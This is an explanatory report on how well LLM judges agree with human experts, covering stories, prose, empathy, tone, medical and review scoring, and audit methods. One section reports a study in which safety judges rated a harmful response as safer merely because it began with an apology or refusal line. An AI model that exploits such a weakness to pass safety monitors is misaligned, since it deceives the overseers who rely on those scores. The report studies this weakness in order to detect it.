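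The judges were lenient. Most passed more than 96% of the good feedback but flagged less than 25% of the bad. Only about 7.5% of the labelled feedback was bad, so this leniency barely affected overall accuracy.

To correct for it, the researchers wrote an equation for each combination of model and judge:

pass rate = (share of good feedback × specificity) + (share of bad feedback × (1 − sensitivity))

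With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 pass rates and 42 unknowns, which are each model's share of good feedback and each judge's sensitivity and specificity. The researchers looked for the values that best fitted the pass rates. Without human labels, the estimates were off by up to 15.8 percentage points, because a high pass rate can mean either good feedback or a lenient judge. Labels for some of the models help to separate the two. With five labelled datasets, the estimate for the remaining model was off by 1.2 points on average.

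That figure is less impressive than it looks. Each test used five datasets for fitting and only one for testing, and the models were quite similar. In five of the six labelled datasets, between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback was good. Ignoring the judges and guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of only 2.3 points. The correction did better than this guess, but six models are too few to show how well it would work on an unusual one.

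The method also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which Jain and colleagues call a strong assumption. They add that a judge's ability to spot bad feedback may depend on the type of error or on which model wrote the feedback. If a new model made a new kind of mistake, the correction would go wrong in the same way as in the worked example above.

A developer could know the failure rate to within a percentage point or two and still be unable to identify most of the bad feedback. All 14 judges passed the same 26% of the bad feedback, so no voting rule could have caught it. The best rule, which rejected any feedback that at least four judges had flagged, still missed more than two-thirds of the bad feedback.

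All these corrections, including those that use fresh labels, produce only a number. If an audit raises the estimated failure rate from 6% to 10%, the developer learns that the judge has been missing failures, but someone has to read the newly labelled ones to find out that, for example, the assistant has begun to sound cheerful about deaths. That reader also has to recognise the problem. If the experts miss the same things as the judge, or work from a checklist that omits tone, they will label the failure as a pass, and the corrected total will also be wrong.

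### Audits in practice

Some companies already collect new labels regularly. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), Netflix uses a judge to check short explanations of why it recommended a film, such as its similarity to another holiday romance. People rescore about 300 explanations a week. If the judge's scores have drifted from theirs, Netflix tunes the judge again, and a person must approve any change to the judge's rubric.

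If those 300 explanations are chosen at random, a failure that affects 0.5% of explanations has a 78% chance of appearing in any one week's sample and a 95% chance of appearing within two weeks. A failure that affects 0.1% would take about ten weeks to reach 95%. Regular audits can therefore find failures that a single sample of 200 would probably miss, though many customers may see them first.

Netflix also has people write reasons for their verdicts, and uses another model to check whether the judge rejected an explanation for the same reason they did. This is sensible because a judge that rejects a cheerful reply to a bereaved person because it is too short agrees with the experts by accident, and would probably pass a longer reply that was just as cheerful.

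MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, has relied more on invented failures. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how the company adjusted 21 judges that produced too many false alarms. It softened their rubrics, chose a model for each judge, and flagged an output only if the judge failed it on every repeated run. The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the judges still caught every case in a synthetic set of egregious failures.

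The false alarms were a serious problem, since analysts had been wasting nearly all their time on them. But the perfect score covers only extreme failures that somebody had thought to include, and the changes could easily have made the judges worse at catching mild ones. If a single run flags a slightly condescending reply 60% of the time, three independent runs will all flag it only 22% of the time. Runs of one model aren't fully independent, so the real loss would be smaller, but a test set of extreme cases can't measure it.

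In October 2026, Google advised developers to score the same output several times to see whether the judge is stable, compare its verdicts with experts' using a measure that corrects for chance, and use several judges. Each judge can assess one criterion, or different models can score the same output (summarised in Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*).

Comparison with experts is the only one of these checks that can reveal a failure the judges consistently miss, and only if the experts' sample contains it. A judge can pass the same bad reply ten times and look stable. Google suggests that disagreement between models can reveal a decline in scoring quality without immediate human review, which is useful when the models make different errors. If the models all pass the same bad reply, they don't disagree, so developers also need people to read a random sample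 of the outputs that every judge passed.

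## How judges score stories and prose

The four views differ first on whether LLM judges agree less with people about qualities that are harder to check. Stories are a good test because readers can rate the same story for several qualities. A reader can show that a story is detailed by pointing to the details, but whether it is surprising depends on what the reader expected.

Early LLM judges scored stories poorly. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which models such as GPT-4 scored stories on a standard creativity test. Their scores barely correlated with experts' scores, although the experts agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.41).

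Most of the newer tests, like that one, use zero-shot judges, which are given instructions and perhaps a rubric but are not tuned on labelled examples. These tests show what a developer can expect from a judge before calibration.

### Human and AI stories rated on 11 qualities

Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 stories that people had posted on WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum for short fiction, and another 100 from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models. 115 volunteers, from professors to people outside universities, rated stories from 1 to 5 on 11 dimensions of creativity, without knowing who had written them. Of these volunteers, 105 were native Italian speakers. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same stories on one dimension at a time. The table gives the average scores for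 five dimensions.

| | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elaboration (detail and depth) | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Creativity overall | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People rated the two sets of stories much alike, with the AI stories significantly better only on elaboration and authenticity. The judge gave every AI story full marks on six of the 11 dimensions, including creativity and originality, so its scores on those six could not separate good AI stories from weak ones.

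Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased towards AI stories. The overall creativity scores show little sign of this, since the judge rated the AI stories 0.10 points higher than the human ones and people rated them 0.11 higher. The bias is clearer on novelty, where the judge put the AI stories 0.70 points ahead and people put them 0.15 ahead, and on surprise, where people rated the human stories slightly higher. Some volunteers may have read the human stories in an Italian translation by Gemini 3 Pro, which could have made those stories sound more like the AI ones.

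The researchers used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to test whether the judge could at least rank the human stories. Tau is the share of story pairs that the judge and people put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. It was 0.31 for elaboration, which means the judge and people ordered roughly 65% of pairs the same way, and 0.23 for creativity, or roughly 61%. For surprise it was 0.01, which is no better than chance.

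These figures would be low even for a perfect judge, because each story had only 2.2 human ratings on average. Tutone and colleagues do not report how well the volunteers agreed. If one volunteer's ratings had a reliability of 0.25, for example, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of about 0.65, which corresponds to a tau of about 0.45. The judge's 0.31 for elaboration would then be respectable, but its 0.01 for surprise would still be close to zero. The judge's tendency to give nearly everything a 5 doesn't explain the difference either, because its surprise scores varied more than its elaboration scores.

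The judge's scores also had no significant correlation with people's scores for novelty, effectiveness or usefulness. The results for effectiveness and usefulness mean little, because both depend by definition on whether the story suits the writing prompt, and the judge received only the definition and the story.

The judge seems to have scored creativity differently from the volunteers. Its creativity scores were most closely related to its elaboration scores and unrelated to its surprise scores, while people gave higher creativity scores to stories they found novel, original and surprising. A judge like this would reward a writer for adding description to a predictable plot. But the evidence comes from one open model that was already dated, and other judges may weigh these qualities differently.

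### Pairs without obvious faults

WritingPreferenceBench, a test first released in October 2025, is designed to exclude the easy pairs that inflate agreement, such as those where one text has obvious mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 models each write five responses to every request. The requests covered 51 categories, from poems to product manuals. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the request.

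Eleven evaluators with experience of assessing creative writing then scored the rest. They had eight hours of training, which included 50 practice examples and discussion of their disagreements. They scored each response from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 3 (good enough to publish). The researchers kept a pair of responses only if at least two of three evaluators preferred the same one, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too different. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

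The length matching was loose. The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians were closer, at 962 and 792. A judge that favoured longer texts would therefore probably have picked the preferred response more often.

Fourteen zero-shot judges chose the evaluators' preferred response in 53.9% of pairs on average, when guessing would give 50%, but their scores varied widely. In English, Doubao-1.5-Pro scored 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.7%, far more than luck could explain with 1,200 pairs. Doubao's developer, ByteDance, also helped to build the test. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, which is significantly worse than guessing, so it must have detected some real difference between the responses but tended to prefer the one the evaluators didn't.

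Expert disagreement is a weaker explanation for the judges' errors here than in most tests, because the researchers removed pairs that the evaluators found close. In English, the preferred responses averaged 2.91 out of 3 and the rejected ones 1.60, a gap of 1.31 points.

Some disagreement remains after this selection. When three people each prefer one of two responses, at least two must agree, so the agreement rule excludes very little by itself. Most of the filtering comes from the one-point gap, and some gaps that wide will arise by chance when researchers can choose from many responses. As with the unanimous code summaries, a further reader would sometimes have disagreed with the label, but Ying and colleagues do not report how often.

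The best result in the study came from RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small reward model, which is a model trained on people's preferences to score outputs, usually for training other models. It matched the labels on 81.8% of English pairs and 73.3% of Chinese ones. Nothing can predict random labels that well, so the English labels must be consistent enough for a judge to match at least about 80% of them. The 14 judges averaged about 55% in English, so most of their disagreement with the labels must be their own error.

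It is unclear why this one model did so well. The researchers credit its design, which has it write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. But two related reward models also reason first, and they scored only 56.8% and 62.5% in English. RM-Mistral-7B, which gives a score without any reasoning, reached 62.6%. Among the LLM judges, reasoning models did no better than others. This single result is not enough to conclude that asking a judge to reason will give it taste.

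### Results by genre

The next table averages the 14 judges' accuracy in each genre and sets it beside the best reward model's.

| Genre | Judges, English | Judges, Chinese | Best reward model, English | Best reward model, Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Functional documents | 62% | 46% | 79% | 69% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% | 76% | 56% |
| Non-fiction | 56% | 61% | 91% | 79% |
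| Fiction | 53% | 66% | 90% | 86% |
| Humour | 49% | 45% | 73% | 68% |
| Poetry | 65% | 56% | 92% | 82% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% | 86% | 73% |
| Role-play | 50% | 47% | 66% | 85% |

Functional documents such as résumés and product manuals rank near the top in English and near the bottom in Chinese, while fiction does the reverse, so checkability alone doesn't explain the rankings. All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, which suggests that they shared a preference the Chinese evaluators did not have.

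The most extreme figures come from very few texts. Judging by the percentages, there were only 25 pairs of English poems, 23 of English scripts and 11 of each in Chinese. One reward model's 18.2% on Chinese poetry, which the researchers highlight as a catastrophic failure, means it got two of 11 pairs right. The judges' 65% on English poetry is therefore poor evidence that they read poems well, and their 32% on English scripts may depend heavily on which scripts were chosen.

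The evidence that judges fail on humour is more reliable, because it comes from about 200 English pairs and 110 Chinese ones, and the judges did slightly worse than guessing in both languages. Much of the humour is unusual, including fan fiction, gaming jokes and deliberate nonsense from internet subcultures. A reader has to know the subculture to see why a piece works.

Other tests of humour give mixed results. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) used oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give funny answers to a prompt. The LLM judges gave high scores to answers unrelated to the prompt, which people consistently found unfunny. In *HumorRank* (2026), however, three people compared 90 pairs of jokes, and Llama 3.3 agreed with two of them about as well as people agreed with each other. This is some evidence that LLMs can judge some kinds of humour, although 90 pairs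 could easily be too few to reveal a real difference between the two levels of agreement.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

The judges in the original test date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) gave 263 of the pairs to newer models as part of a larger test, LongJudgeBench. They showed each pair in both orders, averaged the results, and counted how often a judge chose the response in the same position both times.

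Such a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, so each of these pairs adds exactly 50% to its accuracy. Removing them gives the accuracy on pairs where the judge had a stable preference, which is the last column below. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, it is (58.4 − 0.62 × 50) / 0.38, or about 72%. (The calculation assumes that the judges declared no ties.)

| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Pairs decided by order | Accuracy on the other pairs |
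| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B with thinking | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7% | 57.2% | 46% | 55% |

With 263 pairs, each accuracy could be off by about six points either way, so most of the ranking is unreliable. None of these judges beat the 2025 scores of Doubao-1.5-Pro, although the pairs are not exactly the same. Between the two tests, models got much better at other tasks, but their taste in prose, as these evaluators measured it, barely improved. Stronger models released since then may do better.

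Judges with similar accuracy can fail in different ways. For most pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on which text came first, but it was usually right about the rest. A developer could run it in both orders and send the pairs with conflicting verdicts to a person. That would help much less with Kimi-K2.6, whose verdicts rarely changed with the order but were still wrong on more than two-fifths of the pairs.

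The rubrics made almost no difference on creative writing. Across the eight judge set-ups tested, average accuracy was 57.7% without a rubric and 57.8% with one. On research reports, rubrics raised it from 54.8% to 70.8%. This supports the idea that judges do better on qualities people can put into rules.

But judges found a task with a correct answer no easier until they were given that answer. In another part of LongJudgeBench, they decided whether the final answer to a hard problem was correct. They scored 54.9% when they saw only the answer being judged, slightly worse than on creative writing, and 81.7% when Chen and colleagues also gave them the correct answer. Judges can't get the same help with stories, because there is no correct answer for how moving a story should be.

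### Which literary qualities judges score worst

A study of very short Persian texts, many of them one sentence long, gives the most useful ranking of qualities because it also measured how well the raters agreed. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, recruited five graduate students, all native speakers, who met to agree on the criteria and then scored 200 texts on a three-point scale. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Seven zero-shot judges, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored the same texts.

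The table shows the judges' rank correlations with the students, averaged over both kinds of text. The human ceiling is again calculated from the reliability of the five students' average score.

| Quality | Judges with people | Human ceiling | Share of the ceiling reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.63 | 63% |
| Fluency (number of ideas) | 0.33 | 0.70 | 47% |
| Elaboration | 0.34 | 0.75 | 46% |
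| Creativity overall | 0.27 | 0.70 | 38% |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.64 | 22% |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.63 | 12% |

The rubric defined attractiveness as harmony between word choice, rhythm, imagery and tone, which is close to what most people mean by good prose. The students agreed about attractiveness as well as they agreed about originality, but the judges' correlation was more than five times as high on originality. Disagreement among the students therefore cannot explain the judges' weak results on attractiveness.

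Differences in definition largely explain why originality comes first here, while the judge in the Italian study failed on novelty and surprise. Under the Persian rubric, a recognisable cliché scored low and an unexpected combination of words scored high. A language model should be good at recognising common phrases because it has been trained on so much text. In the Italian study, novelty meant a fresh central idea and surprise meant an unexpected turn, and a writer can achieve either without unusual phrasing. The judge's scores did correlate significantly with people's on that study's measure of originality, which also concerned clichés.

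LLM judges still scored attractiveness poorly under more elaborate methods. Modarres and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 examples with human scores, took majority votes among three models, and had three models debate their scores. The best correlation with human scores was 0.18, and none of the correlations differed significantly from zero. Asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two texts was more attractive gave a higher correlation, 0.34, but the same method gave only 0.14 and 0.20 with the other two models tested.

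Paraphrasing the question also changed the scores a great deal. Claude's new fluency scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with its earlier ones. A judge whose ranking changes this much under the same criteria cannot agree closely with people under both wordings.

Judges even did poorly on some qualities that software could check. A count of the different words in each Persian text, leaving out common ones such as "and", correlated at 0.67 with the students' elaboration scores, about twice the judges' average. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars scored 150 AI-written poems in the style of the Tang dynasty, whose regulated verse follows strict rules for tone and rhyme. They marked down one model's poems for breaking the rules of prosody, but the LLM judges overlooked the violations.

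Checkability is therefore only part of the explanation. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose in *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity* that agreement depends on what evidence a judgment needs. They asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that people use to judge creativity. The models rated novelty most important and gave little weight to context, such as a product's brand or whether it is fashionable. When the same models scored 1,103 ideas for solving business and environmental problems, their scores correlated with those of trained raters at between 0.41 and 0.52.

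In another experiment, information about the context of 15 products significantly changed people's creativity ratings but hardly affected the models'. This is not necessarily a fault in the models, since a good judge of prose might want to ignore some context, such as the author's fame. But other context does bear on literary quality. For example, a plot twist that delighted readers ten years ago may now be stale.

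The evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Zero-shot judges do best on qualities they can identify from the wording, such as clichés and, less reliably, detail. They do worst on surprise, emotion, humour and the overall appeal of the prose, which depend more on how a text affects a reader. The ranking of these last four is uncertain because the studies used different texts, languages and statistics.

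### What changes when judges learn from preferences

Judges trained on people's choices do better than zero-shot judges. In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the best zero-shot judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with Reddit users' preferences on 73% of 2,480 story pairs, and trained reward models agreed on 78%. The zero-shot figure is much higher than the 53.9% average on WritingPreferenceBench, probably in part because some of the Reddit stories are careless, which makes their pairs easy to judge.

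Professional writers' preferences seem harder to predict. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) had screenwriters choose the better continuation of a story in more than 4,000 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw each pair in both orders and agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third. Random guessing would have agreed both times on a quarter. A judge trained partly on the screenwriters' choices reached 68% accuracy on 500 new pairs, compared with 54% for a conventional reward model.

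In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared one model before and after training. The model had to pick the best of four stories, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also sorted the stories by the quality that most clearly set the best one apart.

| Deciding quality | Qwen3-8B before training | After training | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creativity | 53.1% | 78.8% | 25.7 |
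| Characterisation | 47.0% | 71.6% | 24.6 |
| Coherence | 55.8% | 77.5% | 21.7 |
| Relevance | 48.5% | 69.1% | 20.6 |
| Fluency | 60.4% | 74.2% | 13.8 |
| All | 53.5% | 75.0% | 21.5 |

The trained model also beat GPT-4o, the best zero-shot judge in the test, which scored 66.3%. The gain was largest for creativity and smallest for fluency, so a model may be able to learn to judge a quality from examples even when that quality is hard to state as a rule.

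However, the trained model may partly have learned to agree with other language models. By Xia and colleagues' counts, another language model chose the better story in more than half of the 100,000 training pairs. The test labels have the same weakness as the experts' endorsements in *R²-Write*, because four models voted on most of the test stories before people checked the result. If the models that chose the training stories undervalue surprise or emotion, the trained model would learn to do the same, and a test that began with similar models' votes would be unlikely to reveal it.

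## How judges score tone, empathy and professional work

Most of the text that companies give to LLM judges is everyday writing, such as customer-service replies, health advice and reports, rather than fiction. A judge may misread the tone of this text, for example by scoring a phone company's cheerful reply to a bereaved customer as kind, or the tone may affect its score for something else, such as safety or accuracy.

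### Empathy in conversations

The best evidence that LLM judges can read tone comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They collected 200 text conversations in which one speaker describes a personal problem and the other offers support. Three experts, a group of crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 questions from four existing or new questionnaires. The models gave similar ratings, so the main results use only Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted with a few worked examples.

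The table shows eight of the 21 questions. Agreement is measured by weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses. The first column gives the median kappa for the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare the judge and the crowd with the experts' median rating.

| | Expert with expert | Judge with experts | Crowd with experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encourages the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
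| Gives emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Gives practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Shifts the focus to themselves | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Paraphrases to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Would make the person feel accepted | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Understands the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismisses the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

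The judge did much better than the crowd but was probably somewhat below expert level. Its kappa of 0.60 seems to match the experts', but the judge, like the story-labelling judge, was compared with a combined rating, which raises its score a little. By the reliability formula given earlier, a fourth expert would probably reach a kappa of nearly 0.7 with the other three combined. The judge's result is still strong for a model that is now well out of date. The experts had little or no training on the questions, and might have agreed more closely with each other if they had been trained.

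The judge did best on things a reader can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. It did worst on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, the question closest to the phone company's problem. In one conversation, the supporter replied that "we all wish things were different". Experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has. The words are friendly, and one crowdworker took them as validating the person's emotions. The question covered only 50 conversations, so the judge's 0.17 is a rough estimate, but the experts agreed far better on the same conversations.

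The experts may not be the right panel, however. For nine of the questions, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine, the crowd's ratings matched theirs better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd and the support seekers may have agreed because both rated generously. But a company that wants its customers to feel understood should probably have some customers rate the replies, even if it calibrates its judge to experts.

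### Formal, casual and condescending

LLM judges can agree closely with people when the question about tone is simple. *ConvoDrift* (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026) used generated conversations in which a user asks for an email, tweet or similar text and then requests a series of changes. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each request asked for a change of tone, and whether the new version was more formal, more casual or neither. Its kappa with the majority vote of three people was 0.89 for the first judgement and 0.93 for the second.

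Many of these requests name the tone they want, as in "Rewrite with a more casual, approachable tone", so recognising them takes little sensitivity. The human labels also weren't independent, because the annotators started with a language model's labels and corrected the ones they thought were wrong. The agreement therefore partly reflects annotators accepting the model's labels, as in *R²-Write*. Kotalawala and colleagues say future work should cover subtler shifts than formal to casual.

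Condescension is a subtler case, since the writer often means well. In *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026) say that even people find it hard to detect. One of their examples is a news story in which a businessman asks, "why not adopt poor families and help them break the cycle of poverty?" The question sounds generous, but it presents poverty as a small problem that kind strangers can fix. The researchers used thousands of labelled examples to train BERT, a small and much older language model, to find such passages. It caught about half of them, and more than two-fifths of the passages it flagged were not condescending according to the human labels. A current LLM would probably do better, but the result shows that a classifier can miss much of this tone even after that much training.

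*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people who rated the same telecom and retail customer-service conversations. The judges' reliability depended on which quality they were scoring and how the researchers had set them up. A good result for one quality, such as politeness, is therefore little reason to trust the same judge on another.

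### How an apology can change a safety score

A judge that reads tone well can still give it too much weight. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested this in *Safer or Luckier?* with 11 judges and responses to 576 prompts on risky subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. They paired a response with a copy that began with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but was otherwise identical, so a harmful response remained just as harmful. The judge had to decide which version was safer or call it a tie.

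The score for this test is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the apologetic version, minus the share in which it preferred the original. In a second, more realistic test, the judges compared responses from two different models. The researchers added the apology to all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate changed.

| Judge | Preference between near-identical responses | Change in a model's win rate |
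| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The figure people usually quote is 98%, which is how the study's summary rounds the largest effect. It overstates the danger in normal use, because even a very slight preference for apologies can decide every pair when the responses are otherwise identical. Other differences between responses, where they exist, usually matter more. But a change of 15 points is still large enough to reverse many comparisons between models, and a developer could easily mistake it for an improvement in safety.

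The added sentence also announces a refusal, so some of the effect may come from its meaning rather than its tone. Either way, the judges gave credit for something the response didn't do. This is probably because models often apologise when they refuse harmful requests, so an apology is a good clue that a response is safe. If most of the safe responses in a labelled sample begin with an apology, a judge that looks only for apologies will agree closely with the experts but fail on a response that apologises and still causes harm. Judges' agreement with people ranged from 62 to 71% in this study, and those that agreed more were not reliably better at ignoring the apology.

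A majority vote of three judges with different biases reduced the problem but did not remove it. All 11 judges are obsolete, and newer ones may be less susceptible. Developers can easily check their own judge by adding an apology to every response from one version of their product and seeing whether that version's score rises.

### Dietitians, psychologists and doctors

Professional work is also hard to judge because a reader may need training to see what is wrong with a response. In an early test by Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their field, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians on 64% of pairs and with the psychologists on 60%, while dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time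 and psychologists 72%. Lay people agreed with GPT-4 on 80% of pairs in both fields.

Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with both groups of experts by four percentage points. With 25 pairs in each field, that is one extra pair per field, which is no evidence that the instruction helps. Even the gap between lay people and dietitians is only four pairs.

The reasons people and GPT-4 gave for their choices are more useful now than the percentages. GPT-4 generally agreed with the experts about tone, and both favoured answers that were encouraging or told the reader to see a professional. But GPT-4 tended to call the more detailed answer clearer, while the experts wanted short answers in plain words. One psychologist preferred a brief answer because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and extra information might cause needless worry. GPT-4 also overlooked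 some advice that the experts considered harmful, such as an answer that told someone what disorder they probably had from a few vague symptoms.

Later studies in medicine report better agreement. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. Median agreement between judges and experts was 83% in the 13 studies compared on that measure. Median kappa was 0.78 in ten studies, and median correlation was 0.69 in 13. Each median covers only a small share of the 134 studies, and researchers whose judge did badly may have been less likely to publish.

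Judges often did worse on subjective work. A judge that checked 13,290 factual statements in summaries of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of them, while judges scoring mental-health counselling reached 73% agreement. GPT-4o's scores for counselling responses correlated with experts' scores at only 0.48. But the lowest agreement of all, 66%, was on matching medical terms to the right database entry, which requires little taste, and one of the highest correlations, 0.94, was on a rubric for psychological safety. How well developers define the task may matter as much as how subjective it is.

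The review also describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. When experts are split, almost any verdict will match at least one of theirs, so the 83% is weak evidence that the judge was right.

### Literature reviews by people and models

A good literature review summarises the research on a topic and explains how it fits together and what is missing. For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 people who had written AI research papers and showed them pairs of anonymous reviews on topics they knew. The experts chose the better review in each pair on five qualities, including overall usefulness. The researchers collected about 3,000 such judgments of reviews written by people and by nine AI systems.

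They turned the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means the stronger side should win about ten times for each loss. The experts ranked human reviews first for overall usefulness, at 1,669, and GPT-5.2 second, at 1,449. An uncalibrated judge, Qwen3-235B, rated GPT-5.2 at 2,490 and human reviews at 310, which placed human reviews eighth out of ten, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

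Zhao and colleagues then calibrated the judge by adding examples to its prompt. For each new pair, the prompt included up to three earlier pairs with a similar structure and three on similar topics, all with the experts' verdicts. It also included three suggestions for future research from human-written reviews. The next table gives the rank correlation between the judge's and the experts' rankings. The last column, calculated from the study's published ratings, covers only the nine AI systems, without the human reviews.

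| | Before calibration | After calibration | Before calibration, AI systems only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage of the literature | 0.552 | 0.576 | 0.78 |
| Support for claims | 0.442 | 0.673 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 0.467 | 0.649 | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 0.430 | 0.842 | 0.97 |
| Overall usefulness | 0.467 | 0.792 | 0.97 |

The researchers conclude from the first column that judges are better at checking coverage than at judging synthesis, meaning how well a review organises a field and sees what it lacks. The last column points to a different explanation. Among the AI systems, the uncalibrated judge ranked structure and research suggestions almost exactly as the experts did, and coverage was its weakest quality. Most of its disagreement with the experts came from a single entry, the human reviews. (The published ratings don't quite reproduce the first column even with all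 ten entries, possibly because the judge saw only a sample of 500 pairs.)

A judge with this bias could still help a developer choose between AI systems, though nine systems of very different quality are fairly easy to rank. It would be useless for deciding whether AI reviews are as good as human ones. A test like the earlier one on academic peer reviews would not reveal the bias, because the editors in that test also preferred the AI's work.

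The judge was much less accurate on individual pairs than on rankings. It scored about 61% against the experts on overall usefulness, with half a point given whenever an expert had no preference. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time. Qwen3 and a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed about 75% of the time, which fits the earlier evidence of shared errors.

Calibration clearly helped, even with newer judges. On overall usefulness, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.77 to 0.95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.81 to 0.98. Both started well above Qwen3, the study's weakest judge, which gained the most. Randomly chosen examples raised Qwen3 from 0.47 to 0.63, about half of the full gain, and carefully matched examples provided the rest.

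It is harder to say what the judge learned from the examples. The human reviews caused most of the disagreement, so moving them from eighth place to first would restore most of the correlation. The judge could have learned what makes a review well organised, that experts tend to prefer reviews that sound as if a person wrote them, or both. The second lesson would stop working once AI systems learned to write that way. Calibrated results for the AI systems alone would help to show which it learned.

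### Whether an explanation is brief enough

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked 12 people with a software background to pass or fail 24 AI-written explanations of why a program had failed. Three inexpensive models, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, judged the same explanations.

| | People's pass rate | Judges' pass rate | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
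| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests a useful next step | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the first three criteria but not on brevity. The evidence for the first three is weak. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have agreed with people 91%, 78% and 90% of the time on those criteria, slightly more often than the real judges did. The study's consistency figures also imply that no explanation failed any of the three by majority vote, so the test could not show whether the judges would catch a bad explanation.

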